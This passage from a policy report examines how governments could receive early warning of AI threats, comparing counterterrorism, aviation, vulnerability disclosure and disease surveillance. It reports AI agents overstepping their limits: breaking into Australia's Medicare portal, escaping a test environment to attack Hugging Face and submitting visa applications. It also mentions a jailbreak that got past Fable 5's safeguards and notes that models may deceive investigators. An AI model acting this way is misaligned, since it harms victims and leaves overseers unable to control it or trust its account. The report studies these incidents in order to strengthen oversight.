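California law allows, but does not require, the Office of Emergency Services to pass the reports it receives to the federal government. The office has the contacts to do so because it helps run the state's fusion center. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This exemption protects companies' secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the office did with the reports.

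New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In both states, developers can report only the incidents they notice.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for selected users and had the same underlying abilities with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government forced the company to withdraw both.

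Anthropic received the order in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export control powers to bar any foreign national from accessing the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied by shutting off the models for everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

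The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The administration feared that hostile actors would use such methods to hack. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

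Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company had watched a demonstration of what it believed was the technique, and said it had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, and the company doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

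In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). The group numbered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The department lifted the export controls on June 30, and access began to return on July 1 (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Derek Johnson reported for CyberScoop that the two sides had agreed on new guardrails and on classifiers, programs that screen for jailbreaks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what had changed to satisfy the government about foreign users.

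The warning about the jailbreak reached officials quickly, within three days of the model's release. It came from researchers at another company, Amazon, although the government had helped test the model beforehand. The government's reasoning was missing on June 12. Officials could have briefed Anthropic staff with clearances if they knew of a secret reason to think the jailbreak was much worse than it looked. If they knew only what Amazon had found, both sides had roughly the same facts and disagreed about how serious they were.

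They had no agreed way to settle that disagreement. Anthropic promised afterward to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. It also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. With a common scale in June, officials could have compared Fable 5 with other models on the market before deciding to act.

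The order was also a blunt response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. It came ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, Axios reported. A developer deciding whether to volunteer information about a jailbreak now has to consider that officials may take its model off the market, but it might also conclude that resisting them is unwise. After only a few months, it is too early to know which consideration will matter more.

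### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

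The delay occurred between OpenAI and the Australian government. OpenAI may have failed to notice what its agent had done, or people at the company may have known and not told the victim. A reporting deadline would help only in the second case. The first requires better monitoring of agents, or better security at the portal, whose operators might have detected the intruder themselves.

A prompt warning would have been useful even though the damage was small. Staff could have fixed the weakness and checked whether anyone else had used it. Other governments could have looked for similar intrusions while their logs were still recent.

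The Medicare case was one of many. Another OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI's agents had probed the site for weaknesses two months earlier. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026).

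None of the American channels fit these incidents well. CAISI tests models but does not follow every agent a company runs. The clearinghouse handles software flaws, and the NSA partnerships mainly protect developers. California's law would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. Axios reached the same conclusion about state laws and the Hugging Face attack. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Australia is not in the EU.

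Even if Washington had received a report, American officials would still have had to pass the warning to Australia. They could easily have found someone to contact, because Australia is one of the closest US intelligence partners. But NSPM-11's instruction to share findings with allies concerns foreign AI, and the agent in this case was American.

Members of Congress also had to rely on company announcements. After OpenAI disclosed one agent incident, Senator Warner said he had spoken to OpenAI employees, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting DHS intervene, including by ordering a shutdown, when a model takes risky action its developer did not intend. Officials could use that power effectively only if they found out within hours or days, but the Australian government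 had waited about three months to find out.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He had just hosted the leaders of AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

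An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. By October 13 the task force had told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately, Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

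The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on hacking and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

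Michael, a vice chair, has the job most relevant to warning, which is to build a system for developers to give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Reuters reported that on November 12 he told the group about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

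A single system for incidents would fill the gap that the Medicare case exposed. Its value will depend on details the task force hasn't settled, such as whether a developer must report an agent's minor break-in, how soon, and who then tells the victim. No published rule or penalty backs the demand for reports. The demand may still work for a while because developers remember what happened to Fable 5, but a company unsure what counts as rogue behavior can easily persuade itself that an embarrassing incident doesn't qualify.

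Having the DNI as chair helps because Clayton's agencies hold secret intelligence that developers lack, but the DNI's legal powers cover intelligence agencies, not companies. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies for deceiving consumers. This gives the task force some leverage, but it may also make developers' lawyers wary of what they send to the task force. The standards will need to specify whether officials can use a report against the company that submitted it.

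### CISA's absence

CISA is not among the task force's announced leaders, as Geller noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) the day after Trump's announcement. In November, he reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that public discussions of the task force still left out CISA. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

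The administration's arrangements do give civilian cybersecurity officials some role. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, runs a working group with Clayton on the companies' voluntary agreement. Trump's June 2 order also gave CISA a part in the clearinghouse and told it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to better defenses, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Yet nine days after that order, officials were still considering whether CISA itself should use Mythos to scan federal networks (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*).

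The critics have the stronger argument about incidents. The 2022 incident-reporting law will require infrastructure operators to report serious attacks to CISA. If an AI agent breaks into a water company, the company may tell CISA about an unknown intruder while the developer tells Michael's system about an agent that did something it wasn't meant to do. Someone would have to compare the two reports to see that they describe the same event, and the task force has not publicly given anyone that job.

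## How AI warning differs from terrorism warning

Several writers want something like NCTC for AI. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, makes the fullest case in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). She argues that AI companies can see what people ask their models and intelligence agencies know which hostile groups want a weapon, but neither can judge the danger alone. She sees NCTC as a model because it has secret facilities, staff with clearances, and legal rules for handling information about Americans.

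*After Mythos*, a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would make ODNI the federal "fusion point" for AI risks. CAISI, which is better placed to hear from companies, would work with it. Philip Zelikow, the 9/11 Commission's executive director, also wants the intelligence agencies involved. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues argued that, besides checking the safety of companies' products, governments have to find out what hostile people and states might do with the best models, and be able to test this themselves.

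Researchers who prefer other precedents for AI warning mostly omit counterterrorism rather than argue against it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws its lessons from nine safety-critical industries. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues look to how hospitals and transport companies report harm, because many AI risks appear only after a model's release. These choices imply that AI failures are more like equipment faults than conspiracies, so engineers need to hear about them more than intelligence officers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares AI governance with finance, medicines and aviation, and finds partial lessons in each but no complete template.

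### Three kinds of AI threat

Counterterrorism is a better guide to people misusing AI than to other AI dangers. If a group wants to grow a dangerous virus, an AI developer may see its questions, a laboratory supplier its orders, and an intelligence agency its messages. The 9/11 hijackers Mihdhar and Hazmi left similar traces with the NSA, the CIA and the State Department.

When testers find a dangerous capability, they learn what a model could help someone do, perhaps before any customer can use it, so there may be no suspect. Hersman cites a 2025 test on which frontier models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, though she notes that it measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. A finding like this is a strategic warning, whereas watchlists and suspicious activity reports exist mainly to find people. Intelligence is more useful when the model belongs to a hostile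 state, because American testers may have no access to it. Zelikow and colleagues warn that such states may build AI in quite different ways from private companies.

AI systems can also act against instructions. When an agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to attack, investigators have to reconstruct what happened and fix the cause, much as they would after an industrial accident. But an AI system may also mislead investigators, and California's law specifically covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Investigators may therefore have to check the system's account of its actions against other evidence.

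### The conditions compared

| Condition | Terrorism | Misuse of AI | Dangerous capability | AI acting against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly government agencies | Developers, suppliers and agencies | The developer and its testers | The developer, its cloud provider and the victim |
| What the evidence is | Fragments about people | Fragments about people | Tests that others can repeat | Logs, if anyone kept them |
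| How fast the threat changes | Over months or years | With each major model | With each major model | With each major model, and agents can act within minutes |
| How often real cases occur | Rarely | Often in hacking, rarely with biological weapons | Increasingly often | Often, though most known cases are minor |
| Who can act | Police, border officers and the military | The developer and the police | Mainly the developer | The developer and the victim |

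AI warning, like terrorism warning, requires combining evidence from different sources, but most of the means of obtaining that evidence do not carry over, because companies are harder to command than agencies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an AI incident may be scattered among developers, cloud providers and businesses that build on a model, so no single organization sees them all. Even a developer with excellent monitors would still need reports from outsiders. In a study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

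Counterterrorism is a good guide to AI misuse but a poor one to AI capabilities, because the evidence about capabilities is different. A laboratory that doubts a test result can run the test again, whereas an analyst who doubts an intercepted remark cannot ask the speaker to repeat it. Repeating tests should make arguments about capabilities easier to settle, but a model that fails a test may still succeed with better instructions, and testers who agree on a result can disagree about how much it matters. David Cattler, a former head of the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, told AFCEA that reaching a common understanding of information is now a bigger challenge than moving it. Anthropic and the government seem to have had this problem with Fable 5 in June.

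AI can also change much faster than terrorist threats do. Hazmi spent about twenty months in the United States before the attacks, and a list of warning signs written when he arrived would still have been useful at the end. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its effort to find software flaws with AI, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Anyone judging the danger from the earlier results would have badly underestimated it. A list of AI warning signs, like the list of suspicious behaviors police use, would need revising with almost every major model.

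Hersman notes that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, while known cases of biological misuse are rare. An AI warning center could therefore count how many of its hacking alerts were right and learn from the mistakes, which counterterrorism agencies have seldom managed to do. With biological weapons, it would face almost the same problem as those agencies, including the many false alarms.

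An AI developer that sees a danger can often respond without waiting for anyone else, because it can close an account or withdraw a model within hours. This is not enough if the customer moves to a competitor, or if the model's weights are public. As Zelikow and colleagues observe, people who download the weights can strip out the safeguards. The developer also loses money by withdrawing a product, so it may have a reason not to use its power to act. The terrorism record offers little guidance on that problem. The D.C. fusion center, for example, lacked the power to act on its warnings in January 2021.

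### What pooling adds

Pooling evidence helps most with misuse. Suppose a developer suspects that a customer is trying to make a biological weapon, and only 1 in 1,000 such suspicions is correct. The odds that the threat is real are then 1 to 999. Each new piece of independent evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not.

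In a hypothetical case, three companies each hold one piece of evidence about a possible threat. One saw strange questions about a virus, another received an unusual order for DNA, and a third delivered laboratory equipment to a false address. Each piece of evidence is five times as likely if the threat is real than if it is not. An intelligence agency also has a report about the customer, which is ten times as likely if the threat is real.

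odds with three fragments = (1 ÷ 999) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ÷ 999

odds with the intelligence report as well = (125 ÷ 999) × 10 = 1,250 ÷ 999

The corresponding probabilities are 125 ÷ (125 + 999), or about 11 percent, and 1,250 ÷ (1,250 + 999), or about 56 percent.

| Evidence combined | Chance the threat is real, if all the evidence is independent | Chance if the fragments all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
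| The suspicion alone | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One fragment | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two fragments | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Three fragments | 11% | 0.5% |
| Three fragments and the intelligence report | 56% | 5% |

Without pooling, each company would put the chance at 0.5 percent and the agency at 1 percent, so all four could reasonably do nothing. Pooling raises the chance to 56 percent, which is good grounds for an urgent investigation but far too low to treat the customer as guilty. Pooling can also help clear people. If a university confirmed that the customer ran a vaccine laboratory, and that fact was ten times likelier for an innocent customer than for a guilty one, the chance would fall to 11 percent.

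Most of the gain is lost if the fragments all come from one source. For example, the other two companies might have flagged the customer only because the first company warned them. An analyst who didn't know this would report a 56 percent chance when the right figure was about 5 percent. If the intelligence report was also based on that warning, the right figure would be 0.5 percent.

It is easy to mistake repeated reports for new evidence. DHS officers at fusion centers sometimes repackaged old press reports as new intelligence, and public records of AI incidents also contain a lot of repetition. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news coverage, had 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A reader who treated every report as separate evidence would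 count the average incident more than four times.

Protecting sources makes the problem worse, because a developer could receive its own tip back from an agency, in a tear line or an anonymous report, and take it as confirmation. Whoever pools the evidence has to track each fragment's origin, even if readers never see it, and know whether the fragments concern the same person. Hersman proposes that companies share suspicious patterns but not logs that identify users. This protects privacy, but it might leave the three companies in the example unable to tell that they had the same customer.

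The calculation matters less for the other two kinds of threat, which have better precedents than counterterrorism. Testers who doubt that a model has a dangerous capability will usually learn more by testing it again than by collecting opinions about it. If an AI agent has broken into a computer, the agent's developer and the victim need to match their logs to work out what the agent did.

### Near misses in aviation

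On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in April 1976.

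Pilots, controllers and mechanics voluntarily send reports to a system that their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for and NASA runs. NASA has no power to punish anyone. Its analysts remove identifying details, publish the most useful reports, and alert the authorities to hazards. The pilot Gabriel Accascina describes the incentive to report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* He once flew into restricted airspace because another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction. Reporting it promptly gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation and let other pilots learn from the misunderstanding.

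NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280. It says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades, but better equipment and training probably explain some of that.

Even a good reporting system depends on someone using what it collects. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In the last seconds, the helicopter's crew did not hear an instruction to pass behind the airliner because the radio call was blocked. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress the board had found that pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to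 October 2024. Tracking data showed that helicopters and airplanes came within about a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month.

An automated system also produced 874 reports of possible risks in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, because they were looking mainly for broken rules. The FAA had access to many of these sources and still missed the danger, much as NCTC and the CIA had both parts of the Abdulmutallab intelligence. Controllers had also grown used to false alarms. By one estimate, 81 to 87 percent of their collision alerts are a nuisance.

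AI has no widely adopted system for near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and the European Union's definition of a serious incident excludes them. In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organizations could learn confidentially from AI security incidents. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The proposal offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose incidents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Its backers expect companies to join anyway because security teams are used to sharing, though nearly all participants in the government's automated cyber exchange only received information.

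Accascina likes the idea but objects that the plan has no neutral public body to play NASA's part. He wants companies' reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public. A commenter, Justin Philip Flores, raised a harder objection. Air traffic controllers can see a plane go astray before the pilot reports it, but the public often learns of an AI incident only when the company discloses it. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity pilots get. It would be a bigger concession, since a pilot's report usually concerns a personal mistake, while a company might seek protection for harm done by its product.

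Aviation also has professional investigators and fairly uniform equipment. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and have no comparable investigators. A one-paragraph news story about a misbehaving agent is much less useful than an account by people who have examined the agent's logs and interviewed its operators.

### Disclosure of software flaws

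Security researchers use a deadline to make sure that a warning gets attention. They tell a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and, by convention, publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The delay gives maintainers time to write the fix and users time to install it. A maintainer who ignores the warning knows that attackers will soon be able to read about the flaw. DHS faced no such deadline when it received the D.C. fusion center's warning in December 2020.

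Project Glasswing tested this system with an unusual number of warnings. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software and that maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Many reports were less than 90 days old, and some fixes had probably gone uncounted. But maintainers were also overloaded, because AI had made flaws much easier to find and people still had to check and fix them. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

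The backlog remained in September. Garrity (2026), who writes for a company that sells data on software flaws, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that only about a tenth of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached its public disclosure ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both the AI and the maintainers had rated, the AI rated 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. A fusion center that used AI to scan for threats could likewise receive more serious-looking alerts than its staff could check.

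The method works well for a browser bug found by an AI, because the browser has a known maintainer who can fix it. It works less well for flaws in AI models themselves, because a jailbreak may work on models from a dozen companies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organizations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default. They also compared 12 reporting systems. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. A researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell everyone affected, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to send one report to many organizations, but in July it could deliver to only a few.

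A deadline for publication could also be dangerous. If a model can explain how to make a virus more contagious, its developer may be unable to remove that knowledge reliably, and publishing the prompt that elicits it would help people who want to do harm. Warnings about biological risks therefore need a restricted channel like the one Hersman wants, even if most reports of AI flaws do not.

### Disease surveillance

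Public health agencies can use a target called 7-1-7 to find where a warning was delayed. Officials should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete the first response within another seven. Because each stage has its own deadline, a country can tell whether it needs better laboratories or just a better contact list.

Thailand applied the 7-1-7 target for outbreak detection, notification and response to 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) found that detection was on time in 85 percent of events, notification in 73 percent and response in 83 percent. Half of the events met all three targets, compared with 27 percent in an earlier study of five countries. For the most dangerous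 diseases, notification and response were on time in at least 95 percent of events but detection in only 71 percent, so faster reporting rules would have made little difference to these outbreaks.

Neither the FBI nor DHS ever produced figures like these for terrorism warnings. Such figures would be just as useful for AI warnings. In the Medicare breach, separate dates for detection and notification would show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or to notify others about it.

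The start of an AI threat is harder to date than that of a virus, which can be said to emerge when the first patient falls ill. A dangerous AI capability might emerge when training ends, when a tester finds it or when someone works out the right prompt. Counting cases is also difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a rise in recorded AI incidents can reflect more press attention or wider use as well as more harm per use. Abraham and colleagues propose that experts judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control, because statistical models alone proved inadequate. Their incident data on self-driving cars arrived an average of 170 days late, far too slow to meet a target measured in days.

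Disease surveillance also has many independent observers. Doctors across a country can report the same outbreak, and most have no reason to hide it. But the only people able to notice a problem with an unreleased AI model may work for the company that wants to sell it.

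## The proposed AI threat fusion center, judged by the earlier record

In July 2026, Hersman proposed an AI threat fusion center where AI companies would share information that only they have, and the government would share some of its own in return. She published the idea two weeks after Anthropic got Fable 5 back, and compared the handling of that dispute to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

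### What Hersman proposed

The center would be a permanent body with its own secure rooms, computers approved for classified work, and staff with clearances. It would start with biological weapons, because several channels already cover hacking threats, and then take on chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

Companies would send the center dangerous prompts and the answers their models gave, patterns of suspicious behavior, test results, and signs that a foreign government was targeting them. They could also ask the center whether publishing a finding would help someone build a weapon. They would withhold trade secrets and any logs that identify users.

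The government would send intelligence about who wants such weapons and how they are trying to get them. If the CIA learned that a foreign weapons program could not keep a toxin stable in storage, for example, it could tell a developer, which could then look for customers asking about that problem and tune its classifiers to catch them. Without that intelligence, the developer would have to guard hundreds of topics equally.

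The center's analysts would combine the two kinds of information, write assessments, test models using classified data and issue warnings in a crisis. They would not collect intelligence abroad or enforce the law at home. Hersman models the center on NCTC, and like NCTC it would bring together the NSA's technical staff and the CIA's analysts. Unlike NCTC, it would give companies a share in running it.

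Few company employees would see classified information, because clearances are slow and she assumes that only US citizens would get them, which excludes many AI researchers. A small group of cleared experts would do most of the work. Officials could brief others once on a particular secret, and everyone else would rely on tear lines and on reports that are declassified after a set time.

Hersman wanted officials to use the 120 days after her article to involve the companies and decide where to house the center. That period ended in mid-November, and none of the channels open to companies in December did what she described.

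### How the other plans differ

| Plan | Who would receive AI warnings | Would companies have to report? | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman | A new center, home undecided | No, but legal protection would encourage it | The center would warn agencies and companies |
| IAPS | ODNI, working with CAISI | No | Agreed signs of danger would trigger agreed responses |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | CAISI | Not at first, with a compulsory plan in reserve | A White House working group would use prepared playbooks |
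| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | CAISI or the export control bureau | Congress might require some public disclosure | The receiver would pass warnings to an agency such as DHS |
| House Intelligence Committee | No new body | It made no proposal | Intelligence agencies and policymakers would consider how to prevent misuse |

IAPS is the most specific about responses. It proposes that ODNI, CAISI and the national cyber director agree on measurable signs that AI is approaching a dangerous level and attach a response to each, such as tighter export controls. In an emergency, a council would call in outside experts the government had already cleared.

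The CNAS plan, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), dates from before the dispute over Fable 5. It argues that CAISI should lead because the government mainly lacks technical skill, and secret reports are of little use to people who cannot interpret them. It also calls for legal protection for company employees who report dangers. Like the CNAS plan, CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* calls for sharing intelligence with developers, but it puts much more weight on telling the public.

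The House committee's recommendation on AI is the vaguest. The committee used the term "black swan", which usually means a disaster that almost nobody foresaw, for the risk that terrorists would use AI to build weapons of mass destruction. It found no single answer and asked officials to "carefully consider" how to prevent this, while the intelligence agencies adopted advanced AI faster. It did not say who should be in charge. In 1995 the intelligence community also foresaw terrorist attacks inside the United States, but six years later nobody had the job of looking for foreigners coming to carry them out.

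### Where the center would sit

ODNI has the best access to classified information and already runs NCTC. But in 2025 it broke up its center on weapons proliferation and biological threats, which had some of the expertise Hersman wants the new center to start with. It has also lost many of the officers on loan from other agencies who would bring in those agencies' files.

CAISI knows the companies and can test their models, but it is small. Egan and colleagues put its 2025 budget at $10 million to $20 million. The top salary in the government's budget for AI evaluation was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. CAISI's other disadvantage is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. CSET's alternative, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would be an even stranger agency for companies to confide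 in, because it is the part of the department that administers export controls. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends enlarging CAISI and having it also coordinate the response to AI crises.

CSET would have DHS lead preparations for AI emergencies because it already works with the agencies responsible for power, water and hospitals. That role is sensible, but the department's intelligence office handled the warnings before January 6 so badly that it is an unattractive place to put the center.

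The center could also be run outside government. Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI* argues that companies cannot share findings with each other without antitrust risk, and that they are afraid to speak publicly about dangers in a rival's model. The institute proposes to serve as a nonprofit clearinghouse. A nonprofit could collect companies' reports and remove their names, as NASA does with pilots' safety reports, but agencies would still decide which government secrets to share with it.

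The division of work that IAPS suggests fits what ODNI and CAISI each know, but each could assume that the other was following a lead, as the CIA and NCTC could in 2009. Officers from ODNI and CAISI should probably work in one team under one leader, with a named person responsible for each case. The post-9/11 record supports that arrangement more clearly than it supports housing the center in any particular department, and it does not show which department companies would trust.

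### Voluntary or compulsory reports

Even well-meaning companies have reasons to stay silent. Egan and colleagues cite the case of Anthropic, which critics attacked after it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when encouraged to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. In later tests, several rivals' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on weapons tests, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

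If every company had to report, all would face the same embarrassment. Egan and colleagues would keep the system voluntary but prepare a compulsory one in case companies stopped cooperating. One possible tool was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The government used that power for 17 industry studies between 2018 and 2024, but the relevant authorities had lapsed by the time Egan and colleagues wrote.

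Voluntary information sharing has a poor record, and requiring it has not worked much better. Most participants in the government's automated cyber exchange sent it nothing, and CIA officers failed to watchlist Mihdhar and Hazmi in January 2000 although they were required to. But the exchange gave companies nearly the same benefits whether or not they contributed. Hersman's center could get more voluntary reports, because it would have few members and could offer them intelligence they can't get elsewhere.

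The best arrangement may be to require companies to report a short list of plain facts, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's escape from a test, and to make reports of suspicions voluntary. A company has little room to dispute whether its weights were stolen, but a duty to report every suspicious customer would overwhelm the center with reports filed only to protect the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that confusing the different ways of passing on information could produce systems that are hard to enforce and damage cooperation on safety. This is a reason to keep compulsory and voluntary reports separate, even if the same analysts read both.

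Congress has not settled which incidents would count. Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

### The barrier between sharing and punishment

Hersman would bar officials from using the center's data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Read literally, this would prevent the FBI from arresting a customer whom a developer had reported for trying to make a biological weapon. She presumably wants to protect the company that sends the report, and the law would have to specify that the ban covers only action against that company.

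The White House task force shows why companies might want that protection. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and the task force's reporting system is meant to collect many of the same facts. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

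The investigation began in the summer, before Trump created the task force, so it was not prompted by reports to the task force. A company's lawyers will still ask whether the next report could end up in the FTC's files. Stan reported that the task force's leaders have also warned that they will not tolerate "inadequate corrective action", so a company that reports a problem should expect them to judge how it responded.

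A complete barrier would protect too much, because a dishonest company could send the center its most embarrassing documents just to keep them from the FTC, which is supposed to catch companies that deceive their customers. The 2015 cyber law has a narrower rule. It protects a company from lawsuits for sharing information about a break-in, but not from lawsuits over the break-in itself. Under a similar rule for AI, the FTC could not obtain or use a company's report to the center, but it could investigate the same incident through the company's own records or a victim's complaint.

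The wall between intelligence and criminal cases shows that even a narrow rule can do harm if it is badly written. Officials came to believe it forbade more than it did, and as a result they kept a *Cole* investigator out of the search for Mihdhar. The center's rule should be short enough for a duty officer to apply at night, and a lawyer should be on call to settle doubts.

Hersman also points out that a company might break the law by reporting a finding. Export control laws restrict some weapons-related information, so a company that sent a finding to the wrong person could face fines or prosecution. Keeping the FTC away would not solve this. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change those laws, and she wants legal protection like that in the 2015 act. Congress has since let that act lapse twice, and a company deciding whether to share its worst test results would want more reliable protection.

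### Who screens the reports

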